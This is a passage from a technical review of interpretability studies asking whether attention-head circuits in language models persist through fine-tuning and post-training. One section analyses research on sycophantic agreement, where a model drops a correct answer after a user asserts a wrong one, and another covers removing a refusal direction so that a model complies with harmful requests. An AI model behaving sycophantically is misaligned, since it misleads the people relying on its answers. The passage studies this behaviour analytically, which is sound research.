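Vicuna is the only chat assistant of the three. Its accuracy on the task hardly changed, and the base model's circuit still accounts for nearly all of that accuracy. With 500 prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the differences between 0.65, 0.66 and 0.67 mean little. These results are good evidence that the heads survived supervised training on conversations, but the comparison doesn't test the effect of RLHF.

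In Goat, the old circuit alone scores 0.73, higher than the entire base model. The same heads thus do more after training, as they did in GPT-2 small after fine-tuning on IOI sentences. They account for 7 of the 16 percentage points that Goat gained, and the other 9 depend on heads outside the circuit. But Prakash and colleagues left all the MLPs switched on in every test, so changes in Goat's MLPs could have produced some of the improvement that appears to come from the 72 heads.

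### Did the arithmetic models gain new heads?

The new circuits in Goat and FLoat each have 175 heads, more than twice as many as Llama's circuit. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added components, but their figures make this doubtful for three reasons.

Path patching ranks heads but does not determine how many to keep, so the researchers chose the number by hand before pruning. They started with 90 heads for Llama and 200 for each arithmetic model. Pruning removed 18 heads from Llama's list and 25 from each of the others, so the difference in size was already there before pruning.

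The base model reaches an accuracy of 0.77 with Goat's circuit, compared with 0.66 with its own, so many of the apparently new heads must have been useful for the task before any arithmetic training.

Finally, the search for circuits seems to be noisy. Prakash and colleagues describe the larger circuits as approximately containing the smaller one, but each contains only 54 of the smaller one's 72 heads when compared group by group. Of the 18 missing heads, 13 are value fetchers, the group that copies the answer. The lists also differ between Goat and FLoat, which were fine-tuned from the same base model on the same data. Going by the published lists, they share only 40 of their 68 value fetchers, although each one's circuit achieves at least 93% of the full model's accuracy when used in the other. Since two such similar models can differ this much in their lists of heads, a difference between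 the lists for a base model and an assistant is not good evidence of migration.

### Heads that work against the answer

In the top row of the table, Llama-7B answers 66% of the prompts correctly when intact and 77% when everything outside Goat's circuit is switched off. This suggests that something outside the circuit suppresses correct answers. Prakash and colleagues suspect negative heads, like those that lower the logit for "Mary" in GPT-2 small.

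Vicuna behaves almost identically to the base model, improving from 0.67 to 0.76 when the same heads are switched off. In Goat and FLoat, switching them off no longer helps. So whatever interferes with the task in the base model remained after training on conversations, at about the same strength. Arithmetic training seems either to have weakened this interference or to have made the right answer strong enough to overcome it.

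Nobody has identified these heads, and they may not be copy-suppression heads. A head that attends to the wrong box and promotes its contents would have the same effect on accuracy. Testing the heads outside Goat's circuit one by one, in both Llama-7B and Vicuna, would show whether copy suppression is involved.

Other heads also seem to take over the copying more effectively after fine-tuning when the value fetchers are switched off. With all the value fetchers in its own circuit off, the full Llama-7B model still answers 19% of the prompts correctly. Goat answers 41% and FLoat 51%, even though they lose 68 heads and Llama loses only 40. Chhabra and colleagues similarly found that self-repair in GPT-2 small grew with further training. The comparison here is less direct because the models start from different accuracies and each loses a different set of heads.

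### Finding the step that improved

Prakash and colleagues used cross-model activation patching to find out why the arithmetic models do better. They moved the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B. Replacing the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Replacing the position transmitters' outputs also raised it substantially, but by less.

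Their explanation is that the arithmetic models pass on better position information and fetch a better representation of the object. The value fetchers provide only weak evidence of where the improvement starts. They act last, so an improvement anywhere earlier in the model would appear in their output, and replacing the output of nearly all of them comes close to copying in the finished answer. The transmitters' result is more useful because it shows that part of the improvement already exists one step before the value fetchers. That part could still have begun earlier, for example in the MLPs that process the list.

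The transplants also show that the models' internal representations remained compatible. Llama-7B could use outputs that Goat had computed, although nothing in Goat's training required it to keep representing objects and positions the same way.

### Answers pulled toward an irrelevant number

An irrelevant number in a prompt can pull a model's estimate toward it, an effect known as anchoring. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the circuit behind this effect in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and their instruction-tuned versions. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options. Before each question, they placed a sentence about a slot machine that contained a low number, a high number or a string of X's. Both numbers were among the options. The score was the logit of the right option minus the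 logit of the option that matched the number.

Each circuit consisted of the 5% of a model's connections that EAP-IG, the gradient-based method, ranked highest. The circuits in a base model and its instruction-tuned version shared 64% to 66% of their connections, whereas two random selections of that size would share 5%. Within one model, the circuits for low and high numbers shared 66% to 71%. By this measure, instruction tuning changed the circuit only slightly more than replacing a low number with a high one did.

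Circuits that share edges can still function differently, so Owusu and colleagues also tested the circuits in each other's models. In the table, a value of 1 means the circuit exactly reproduces the difference that the irrelevant number makes, and values above 1 mean it produces a larger difference.

| Tested in | Number | Model's own circuit | Other version's circuit | Model's own circuit for the other number |
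|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | low | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Qwen instruct | low | 0.89 | 1.86 | 1.74 |
| Llama base | low | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Llama instruct | low | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Qwen base | high | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Qwen instruct | high | 1.07 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Llama base | high | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Llama instruct | high | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Some circuits transfer well between versions and others badly. The base Llama circuit for low numbers scores only 0.17 in the instruction-tuned model. Owusu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changed which connections matter most.

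Part of the failure to transfer may also come from an unreliable choice of edges. The last column shows that using the circuit for the other number changes the score by less than 0.1 in the base models, but by between 0.22 and 0.85 in the instruction-tuned models. In Llama instruct, the circuit for high numbers even explains the effect of low numbers twice as well as the circuit found for low numbers. Small circuits in the instruction-tuned models are evidently unstable even without a change of model, though the cause of this instability is unclear.

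Owusu and colleagues report far better transfer when they average over circuits of all sizes. Circuits from the other version of the model score between 0.90 and 0.99, close to the 0.92 to 0.97 of a model's own circuits, while random circuits score about 0.25 to 0.33. But this average is an area under a curve, and circuits with more than a fifth of all edges make up four-fifths of the curve's width, so it mainly shows that large circuits transfer. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is a detailed account of a small set of components, so the results at 5% are more relevant to it.

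Whether the anchoring effect grew also depends on how it is measured. In Llama, the average effect of a high number on the logit difference grew from 0.31 to 1.41 with instruction tuning, but the shift in the model's average estimate, weighted by the probability of each option, fell from 4.2% of the range to 2.3%. Instruction-tuned models may simply produce larger gaps between logits. If so, any head that affects an answer could look amplified in logits without having more influence over the model's answers.

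### Heads that carry a user's opinion

Sycophantic agreement occurs when a model abandons a correct answer because the user has stated a wrong one. Gupta and colleagues traced similar behaviour to attention heads already present in base models. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the heads that register the user's opinion from those that retrieve the answer, and compares both kinds in Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version.

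They used multiple-choice science questions that the model answered correctly until the user expressed an opinion favoring a wrong option. For each head, they replaced its output at the last token with its output from the same question without the opinion. The score is the fraction of the opinion's effect on the logit difference that this replacement removes. They repeated the test on prompts with no opinion but with the letters of two options swapped. Heads that retrieve answers should matter in both tests, while heads that carry the opinion should matter only in the first.

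In the instruction-tuned model, opinion heads act before layer 17, and answer retrieval heads act from layer 17 on. Patching four opinion heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. These heads seem to carry a pointer to an option rather than the option's content. When Chen, Ying and colleagues moved an opinion head's output into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the original question's answer only about a fifth as much as an answer retrieval head's output did.

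| | Opinion heads | Answer retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads shared by base and instruct | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of heads' effects between the models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of instruct effects against base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the top ten, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the top ten, instruct | 0.116 | 0.118 |

Much like name movers, the answer retrieval heads attend to one of several candidates in the prompt and copy it to the output. Their effects in the two models match almost perfectly, which is some of the clearest evidence that copying heads in a model of this size survive full post-training.

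The opinion heads also persisted, and their average effect probably grew by less than the measured rise from 0.051 to 0.116. Both averages cover the ten heads that were strongest in the instruction-tuned model, and heads chosen for a high score in one model usually score lower in another, even if nothing has changed overall. This bias is larger when the two models' scores agree less closely, as is the case for the opinion heads. The slope of 1.33, which covers all the early heads, suggests growth of about a third. Larger logit gaps in the instruction-tuned model can't explain the growth, because the score is a share and not a number of logits.

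The difference in prompt format is a more serious problem. The instruction-tuned model received its questions in chat format, and the base model received plain text because it has no chat format of its own. Chen, Ying and colleagues matched the wording of the opinion but did not test either model on the other's format. A chat format marks the opinion as coming from a user, which could make the same heads respond more strongly without any change in their weights.

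In a separate experiment, on instruction-tuned models only, the user asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. A largely different set of heads then made the model change its answer, and several of them carried the identity of the original answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer. This resembles copy suppression, since the answer has already appeared in the conversation and the model would otherwise repeat it. But the two mechanisms are probably different, because these heads act in the early layers, before the model has computed an answer that a copy-suppression head could detect. Without the same test on the base model, it is unclear whether post-training created these heads.

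### Heads that work out the task

A model can learn what to do from examples ("Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:") or from an instruction ("Map a country to its capital city"). In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that identify the task in each case, using about 50 simple tasks and several pairs of base and post-trained models.

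They averaged each head's output over prompts that specified a task and that the model completed correctly. They then inserted this average while the model read a prompt that gave no useful information about the task, such as examples with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They summed the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effects to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without examples or instructions.

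Examples and instructions mostly relied on different heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 20 heads for examples and the 20 for instructions had only 4 in common, and in Llama 3.2 3B they had 7. These numbers were the same in the base and post-trained versions. However, the heads that responded only to instructions were on average several layers deeper than the heads for examples in the base models, and at nearly the same depth in the post-trained models.

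This comparison looks more like migration than any other here. Migration is also least surprising in this case, because post-training teaches models to follow instructions, which base models do badly. That weak ability makes instruction heads hard to identify in a base model, so some of the heads found there may have been selected by chance. Base models already copy names well, so post-training is less likely to build a replacement for the name-copying circuit.

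Davidson and colleagues also conclude that post-training did not adapt the heads for examples, but their evidence is indirect. In heads that responded to both kinds of prompt, outputs for examples and for instructions were about as similar after post-training as before. Both outputs could have changed together, which this measure would miss. Comparing the same head's output before and after post-training would settle the question.

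Another experiment added instruction function vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models. In three base models, accuracy rose almost to the level that the same vectors produced in the post-trained models. In the Llama 3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy. Where the transfer worked, the base model could evidently already do the task and needed only a signal identifying it. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, released a version after each training stage. Tests on these versions suggest that supervised fine-tuning and DPO both made such vectors more effective, while the final reinforcement learning stage added little.

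These studies follow a loose pattern in which the heads that retrieve an answer stay in place and the larger changes tend to occur in the earlier signals that determine what they retrieve. In GPT-2 small, too, training on wrong names disabled the name movers through the S-inhibition heads. If this pattern holds generally, a name mover in an assistant should still be able to copy whatever it attends to, but it might attend to something else.

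### The directions that heads read and write

Attention heads pass information to each other through the residual stream, where particular directions represent particular kinds of it. A head with unchanged weights can stop working if earlier layers start writing its input along a different direction. Du and colleagues tested whether several such directions survived post-training, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

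A direction for truth can be computed by averaging a model's internal states over true statements and subtracting the average over false ones. Directions computed this way were very similar in the base and post-trained models. On six sets of statements, a classifier built from the base Llama's direction identified true statements in the instruction-tuned model about as well as one built from that model's own direction. The largest difference was 3.8 percentage points, in favour of the base model's direction. Adding the base direction to the instruction-tuned model's internal states also switched its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as adding its own.

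The refusal direction gave a different result. Du and colleagues found it by subtracting the average state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing the direction should make a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The table gives the share of 100 test requests that each model refused.

| Model and intervention | None | Own direction | SFT model's direction | Base model's direction |
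|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT, removed on harmful requests | 99% | 79% | – | 99% |
| Tülu 3 SFT, added on harmless requests | 1% | 100% | – | 85% |
| Llama instruct, removed on harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |
| Llama instruct, added on harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had little effect on Llama instruct, and Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changed how refusal is represented. The base direction may also have been a poor one. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own direction lowered this to just 17%. Because the model refused so rarely, the direction extracted from it may reflect the topic of the requests rather than refusal. Earlier work by Connor Kissane and colleagues, which Du and colleagues cite, found that a refusal direction from an instruction-tuned model works in its base model.

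Copy suppression depends on other directions, which this study did not examine. L10H7 reads and writes along the directions that the unembedding matrix assigns to words. If post-training barely alters the unembedding and the model still forms its predictions along these directions, the head should keep working. Both conditions are likely to hold, because the unembedding has to turn the final state into sensible words for every kind of text. But refusal shows that behaviours targeted by post-training can be exceptions, and copy suppression might be one because developers sometimes train assistants not to repeat themselves.

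Du and colleagues found that the map of where facts are processed was almost unchanged, but the map is less precise than its high correlations suggest. Before comparing the maps, they divided the range of effects into 20 steps and set everything in the lower half to zero. This method can show that the main locations stayed the same, but a component with a modest effect, perhaps a suppressing head, could appear or disappear without changing the map.

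Du and colleagues also tested whether entropy neurons explain why post-trained models differ from base models in confidence. These neurons, found in the last MLP, raise or lower the model's confidence without changing its token ranking. The ten strongest candidates in each model overlapped heavily between base and post-trained versions and had similar weights, so Du and colleagues ruled them out as the cause. However, neurons with similar weights could still be more active after post-training if their inputs differ.

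Earlier studies cited by Du and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models are more overconfident than base models. Weaker copy suppression is one possible explanation, because the copy-suppression head L10H7 reduces overconfidence in GPT-2 small. There is no direct evidence for this explanation so far, and training on human preferences could raise a model's confidence in many other ways.

Sparse autoencoders allow a broader comparison of internal states. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, respond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

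In 2024, Kissane and colleagues reported that autoencoders trained on base models can usually reconstruct the states of the corresponding chat models too. They would do this badly if post-training had thoroughly changed how the model represents text, so most of the base model's features probably remain in use. This is only weak evidence about circuits, because two models can represent a name in the same way and still differ in which attention heads use that representation and how. Reconstruction can also be good on average even if a few features changed completely.

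### When data, recipe and prompt format differ together

A released assistant usually differs from its base model in several ways at once. It has been trained on new data, often with more than one kind of training, and its prompts use a new format. When a circuit differs between the two models, comparing them can't show which of these changes caused the difference.

The comparison between Goat and FLoat comes closest to isolating one factor, because they share a base model and training data but only Goat's developers used LoRA. Both models reached an accuracy of 0.82, and the base model's circuit reproduced almost the same share of it in each. LoRA is therefore unlikely to be why the base model's circuit survived in Goat. Vicuna differs from both in data, learning rate, training length and format, so its smaller improvement is harder to interpret.

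In the refusal experiments, Du and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and two models fine-tuned from it separately: an SFT model from the Tülu 3 project and an instruction-tuned model from Meta, the developer of Llama. The labels base, SFT and instruct can therefore mislead, because they suggest three successive stages of training. When the SFT model's refusal direction only partly works in Meta's model, the cause could be the later stages of Meta's training or a difference between two unrelated sets of training examples. Comparing checkpoints from each stage of a single training run avoids this problem.

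A shared circuit is easier to interpret than a changed one. The answer retrieval heads that Chen, Ying and colleagues studied had nearly the same effects despite new data, several kinds of training and a different prompt format. This similarity would be misleading only if the effects of those changes cancelled out in head after head. The evidence is stronger when the same result appears across developers and training recipes, as it does for copying heads in Llama-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. However, it covers only questions that both models handle in the expected way, because researchers usually discard the others. Such a comparison will miss any new circuit that an assistant uses only where its base model fails.

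Most of these searches would also miss a change in suppression. Prakash and colleagues discarded heads that did not help with the task. Chen, Ying and colleagues focused on the heads that contributed most to the behaviour they studied, as did Davidson and colleagues. Owusu and colleagues ranked edges by the size of their effect regardless of sign, so their circuits could include suppressing heads but would not distinguish them from the rest. A copy-suppression head could therefore disappear during post-training without much changing the published comparisons of copying heads.

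## Circuits tracked during supervised fine-tuning

Some researchers have saved a model at many points during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and searched for the circuit again each time, which shows changes that comparing only the base model and the finished assistant would miss. Chen and colleagues, who introduced circuit distance, did this with the base models Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They concluded that circuits change so much during SFT that the base model's circuits are a poor guide to those of the trained model. This is the strongest published evidence against circuits surviving fine-tuning.

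### Ten epochs in Mistral and Llama

Chen and colleagues updated all the weights for ten epochs, with 20 observation points per epoch. Each run combined a target task with a second task that represented abilities the model should keep. The second task was usually OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions. The components of their circuits are individual weight matrices, so a head counts as four components (query, key, value and output) and an MLP counts as two. They found each circuit by training an on-off mask over the edges until the remaining edges reproduced the model's output.

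The table shows how much the circuits in Mistral-7B changed from the base model's. Circuit distance is the sum of the changes in the edges' effects, whether different components now perform a function or the same components perform it more strongly.

| Target task | Gain in accuracy (points) | Attention distance (10⁻⁵) | MLP distance (10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–pronoun agreement | 29.7 | 1.89 | 0.98 |
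| Arithmetic | 32.6 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Induction | 23.6 | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| IOI (5,000 examples) | 32.0 | 1.56 | 0.66 |
| Reversing a list | 33.6 | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| True/false logic | 39.5 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Facts (zsRE) | 18.5 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Facts (FEVER) | 15.5 | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Film-review sentiment | 22.5 | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| Ambiguous references (Winogrande) | 14.8 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3.4 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

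Attention changed more than the MLPs on every task except the last, where the MLPs changed slightly more. Circuits also changed when, for three tasks, Chen and colleagues trained on 500 examples that the base model had already answered correctly. The attention distance was still between 0.80 and 1.06, and accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points.

Circuits tended to change more on tasks where the model's accuracy rose more. Across the 11 tasks, attention distance correlates with accuracy gain at about 0.74, calculated from the published figures. Base models already do well on IOI when the score only compares the two names, which suggests that ordinary instruction tuning would change that circuit less than these runs did.

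Chen and colleagues also varied how many other tasks they trained alongside induction. Going from none to ten raised the attention distance from 1.43 to 1.85 and the MLP distance from 0.64 to 0.86. This is relevant to assistants, which are trained on far more than ten tasks.

### The IOI runs

A test of dataset size used IOI as the target, with between 500 and 100,000 training examples. Across that range, the attention distance stayed between 1.50 and 1.57 and the MLP distance between 0.62 and 0.66. Attention therefore moved about 2.4 times as far as the MLPs on IOI, the task for which the name-copying circuit is known.

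Accuracy on IOI rose by 28 to 36 points. A model that gains 36 points must have started at 64% or lower, yet even GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name to the wrong one. The scoring was probably stricter than a comparison between the two names, for example by requiring the right name to be the model's top answer. If so, part of the gain may come from Mistral learning to answer with a name immediately, with little change in how it chooses between the two names.

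Surprisingly, dataset size had little effect on the distance. If every run lasted ten epochs, the largest involved 200 times as many training examples as the smallest, yet its distance was slightly lower. The circuit may have stopped changing early in training. Measurement noise could also account for much of the distance, since larger datasets gave more consistent circuits. Two random samples of the IOI data produced attention circuits with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the smallest run and 0.70 in the largest. For the MLPs, the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.81.

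These runs do not identify any heads, so they do not show whether Mistral's name movers changed, or whether the model has copy-suppression heads that grew weaker or stronger.

### Removing an ability

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Mistral to lose an ability while keeping its performance on OpenBookQA. The ability was either induction, which depends mostly on attention, or the hazardous biological knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, which depends more on MLPs. In some runs they trained only the components in the base model's circuit ("located") and froze the rest. In others they trained an equal number of components chosen at random. They measured forgetting as one minus the accuracy on the ability being removed.

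| Ability removed | Components trained | Forgetting | OpenBookQA accuracy | Attention distance | MLP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | all | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| WMDP-Bio | random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| WMDP-Bio | located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Induction | all | 0.873 | 0.324 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Induction | random | 0.952 | 0.359 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Induction | located | 0.955 | 0.367 | 1.56 | 1.11 |

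Chen and colleagues interpret these figures as showing that attention circuits for skills migrate easily, while MLP circuits for knowledge stay in place. That would explain why the base model's circuit helped with WMDP-Bio but hardly at all with induction. Even on WMDP-Bio, the base model's circuit outperformed random components by only two percentage points in each accuracy measure.

A simpler description fits the distances equally well. When all the weights were trained, the induction circuit changed about 1.5 times as much as the WMDP-Bio circuit, in both attention and the MLPs. In both circuits, attention changed about 1.4 times as much as the MLPs.

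A large distance is also unsurprising when training is meant to remove an ability, because the edges that produced the behaviour must lose their effect or other edges must cancel it. This experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a circuit survives training that preserves the behaviour.

### Old circuits as a guide to further training

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the base model's circuit is a good guide to which components to train to improve a skill. In the arithmetic experiment, they trained either a circuit of 800 components in Mistral-7B or 800 random components with the same proportion of attention to MLP matrices. Both worked better than training the whole model, but the circuit had no clear advantage over the random components. Across sizes from 500 to 4,000 components, arithmetic accuracy ranged from 71% to 76% with circuit components and from 72% to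 75% with random ones.

Accuracy on the companion task, OpenBookQA, was only 24% to 27% in these runs, about what a model would get by guessing among four options. The procedure is therefore a poor model of instruction tuning, which usually preserves most general abilities.

When they instead selected components from the circuit found after ordinary SFT, accuracy improved on both tasks. This is better evidence of real change than the distances are. If training had strengthened every component in the same proportion, their ranking would not have changed, and the later circuit would have offered no advantage. Some components must have become more important relative to others. The most important heads could still have kept their ranks, since a selection of 800 components extends well beyond them.

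### Predicting the circuit before training

A circuit found after SFT comes too late to guide that training. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict it from the base model. They first fine-tune the model very lightly, for one epoch on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate. The resulting small change in the weights, Δθ, indicates the direction in which training will go. They then estimate how much each component would matter if the weights continued in that direction *K* times as far:

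$$E_{\text{after}}\approx E(\theta)+\tfrac12\big[S(\theta)+S(\theta+K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

Here *E* is a component's estimated effect on the answer, θ is the base model's weights, and *S* is the rate at which *E* changes as the weights change. The formula averages the rates at the two ends of the path and multiplies the result by the path's length. Nobody knows in advance how far training will go, so the method averages the estimates over ten values of *K*. It assumes that training continues in roughly a straight line, which is more plausible for a short run on one task than for several stages of post-training.

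Chen, Zhu and Wang tested whether the predictions were useful by giving the highest-ranked components more trainable parameters during LoRA training of Mistral-7B. Accuracy on arithmetic was 76.4% with a random ranking, 83.5% with a ranking from the base model, 99.6% with one from the lightly trained model and 100% with the full prediction. At the level of individual weights, the corresponding figures were 43.8%, 55.8%, 87.2% and 98.8%.

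Unlike in the earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, the base model's ranking clearly beat a random one on arithmetic, but it had no clear advantage on logic problems. A base model's ranking therefore seems useful for some tasks and when used in some ways. The light fine-tuning alone provided most of the benefit, so the components that will become important can largely be identified near the start of training. The full prediction had a larger lead on harder arithmetic, with longer numbers or more steps.

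Ordinary training worked badly in this setting. Updating every weight gave only 15.7% accuracy on arithmetic, close to the 14% or so expected from guessing, since the example questions have seven options. Restricting the updates may have helped partly by limiting damage.

Chen, Zhu and Wang examined the predicted circuits on tasks including IOI and induction. For IOI, they measured how many of the 50 components with the highest predicted importance were also in the top 50 of a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B. Predictions based on 1% of the data matched better on average than those based on 20%. With only one or two examples, the results varied widely and the average match declined. They also report that the predicted circuits resemble those of fully trained models more closely than the base model's circuits do. This supports the view that circuits change during SFT, but also suggests that the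 base model's gradients already indicate the direction of the change.

### How much of the distance could be amplification?

The published distances do not show how much of the change is migration and how much is amplification. Two further numbers would separate them. Let *T* be the total effect of all edges before training and *T′* the total afterwards, both on the same scale as the circuit distance CD. The distance is the sum of all gains and losses, while *T′* − *T* is the gains minus the losses. It follows that

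$$\text{losses}=\frac{\mathrm{CD}-(T'-T)}{2}$$

The losses are zero if every edge doubles its effect. If the entire effect moves to new edges at the same strength, the losses equal *T* and CD equals 2*T*. Chen and colleagues do not publish these totals, so their distances could reflect either case or a mixture.

In GPT-2 small, amplification alone could produce a large distance. After three epochs on IOI sentences, the model's logit difference was 3.25 times that of the base model. If every edge's effect had grown by the same factor, the distance would be 2.25*T*, which is larger than if the circuit had moved entirely to new edges at the original strength.

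Whether dividing by the largest observed range of effects changes this comparison depends on which range Chen and colleagues used. If they used the same divisor for all runs, the ratio between the two cases stays the same. If they took the range from each run, the divisor grows with the effects, so effects that all grew by the same factor could produce at most half the distance of a complete move at the original strength. But without a reference value for a complete move, nobody can tell whether the observed distances exceed that limit.

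The units don't provide a reference value either. The table gives distances of one or two hundred-thousandths. If these were sums of changes divided only by the largest effect, the total change would be tiny compared with that effect. They are probably averages over a very large number of edges, but the paper's formula doesn't include averaging.

Noise also adds to the distance, because the distance sums absolute differences and random errors in opposite directions do not cancel. The attention circuits were less consistent than the MLP circuits between samples of the same data, so noise probably inflates the attention distance more. Chen and colleagues interpret low consistency as a sign that the model has not fully learned the task, which may also be true. Measuring the distance between circuits found with two data samples in the model before fine-tuning would show how much of the reported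 movement occurs without training.

The distance also varies with the method used to find the circuit. In runs that trained only the located components, the distance for arithmetic was 1.27 with edge attribution patching and 1.55 with learned masks. For the choice between "he" and "she", three methods gave distances from 3.27 to 4.66.

In the unlearning experiment, freezing everything except the located components increased the attention distance from 0.84 to 1.05 for WMDP-Bio and from 1.25 to 1.56 for induction. Chen and colleagues suggest that freezing useful components forces the circuit into a worse path. Alternatively, concentrating the same training in fewer matrices may change the effect of each one more, in which case the larger distance would come from bigger changes within the old circuit.

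When Mistral was trained on induction alone, its reported accuracy fell from 45% to 5% after one epoch, was zero for the next three and then recovered unevenly to 88%. The distance reached 1.25 after the first epoch, peaked at 1.65 while accuracy was zero and ended at 1.35. Most of the measured change therefore occurred while the model was losing the ability. Training may have rebuilt the final circuit after this collapse, and a gentler procedure might never have disrupted the original one.

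Some of the published figures also conflict. Chen and colleagues report that Mistral chose correctly between "he" and "she" more than 85% of the time before training, but one of their tables lists gains of 22 to 30 points on that task. The broad finding that attention edges change a lot does not depend on this table, but small differences between the reported distances deserve little weight.

### Arithmetic circuits with changing connections

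In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that the base models did badly, because most earlier studies had used tasks that base models already did well. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, mainly with LoRA. The tasks were addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples and linear functions. With one LoRA setting, Pythia's accuracy rose from 15.7% to 92.7% on sequences and from 39.8% to 96.3% on multiplication and division.

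Wang, Hu and colleagues used EAP-IG to search for a new circuit at the start of fine-tuning and at each of ten later checkpoints, keeping 5% of the edges. Faithfulness stayed above 80% on most tasks, and the lowest value they report for Pythia's main tasks is 77.5%, for addition and subtraction before training. If a model usually gets the answer wrong, a faithful circuit reproduces the computation behind those wrong answers. They did not run the original circuit in the trained models, so the results show that a faithful circuit could be found at every checkpoint, but not whether the original one still worked.

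The rate of change was the average number of nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, divided by the number in the initial circuit. In three tasks examined closely, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Both kinds of change declined as accuracy improved. Most new nodes appeared in the middle and later layers, most edge changes occurred in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. OPT-6.7B, the largest model, had the highest rates of change.

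The rate is lower for nodes partly because a head stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. If a head has ten edges in the circuit and training replaces five of them, half its edges have changed but the node still counts as unchanged. Edges close to the 5% cutoff can also enter or leave the circuit after a tiny change in their scores. The finding that edges change more than nodes is therefore plausible, but the ratio alone doesn't establish that the model has acquired a new algorithm.

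Wang, Hu and colleagues then used the edge changes to improve LoRA. They gave extra capacity to either the five layers with the largest changes or five random layers. On sequences, accuracy was 92.2% with the selected layers and 81.7% with random ones. On multiplication and division, it was 96.0% and 95.5%. Selecting the layers requires a circuit from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so these results, like the experiments by Chen and colleagues, support the value of mapping circuits after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning showed the same pattern of change as LoRA, so LoRA is unlikely to explain why the nodes were stable.

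### Training a circuit to shrink

A circuit can also change greatly in size while the behaviour stays almost the same. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained models to do this deliberately. The method starts with all edges switched on and repeats three steps:

1. Rank the edges by importance and cut up to 30% of them, starting with the weakest.
2. Train a LoRA adapter so that the model, using only the remaining edges, matches the original model's output probabilities.
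3. Keep the cut only if accuracy on the task drops by no more than five points and the model still predicts other text nearly as well. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

The tests covered IOI, induction, subject–verb agreement and completing Python documentation, in GPT-2 small and seven newer models of up to 4 billion parameters. When Senthil Kumar ran the same search with the weights frozen, the circuits had 7.4 times as many edges on average and were larger in 29 of the 32 combinations of task and model. Training had therefore changed how much of the network the behaviour needed, beyond any improvement in the search.

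Ordinary SFT had a similar but weaker effect. Circuits found after LoRA fine-tuning were about half the size of those in the frozen models. Chhabra and colleagues found instead that the IOI circuit grew during fine-tuning, but the two studies used different rules for when to stop removing edges. Senthil Kumar kept the smallest circuit whose accuracy stayed within five points of the full model's. If training makes a model favour the right name more strongly, more edges can be removed before it favours the wrong one. This amplification could make a circuit look smaller under Senthil Kumar's rule, even if all the old heads are still active.

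In GPT-2 small, the condensed IOI circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 in the published circuit. At matched accuracy, the circuit from a frozen model has 61 heads and includes 25 of the 26. The condensed circuit keeps all three name movers and five of the eight backup name movers. Keeping the two copy-suppression heads doesn't help meet the accuracy requirement, because they work against the right answer, but it could help match the original output probabilities.

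The remaining edges were already important before training. In the typical run, all of them were in the larger circuit that EAP-IG found in the original model, compared with 8% of an equally large random set. Condensation therefore mostly concentrates computation in existing edges. The Jaccard index would obscure this, because it is only 0.12 when a small circuit lies entirely within one eight times as large, even though training introduced no new edges.

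### Whether the two sides conflict

The results that favour persistence and those against it come from different kinds of test.

| Study | Components | Training | Base circuit run in the trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chhabra and colleagues | heads | IOI sentences, 1 to 100 epochs | yes |
| Prakash and colleagues | heads | conversations or arithmetic | yes |
| Chen and colleagues | single matrices | one target task plus companion tasks, 10 epochs | no |
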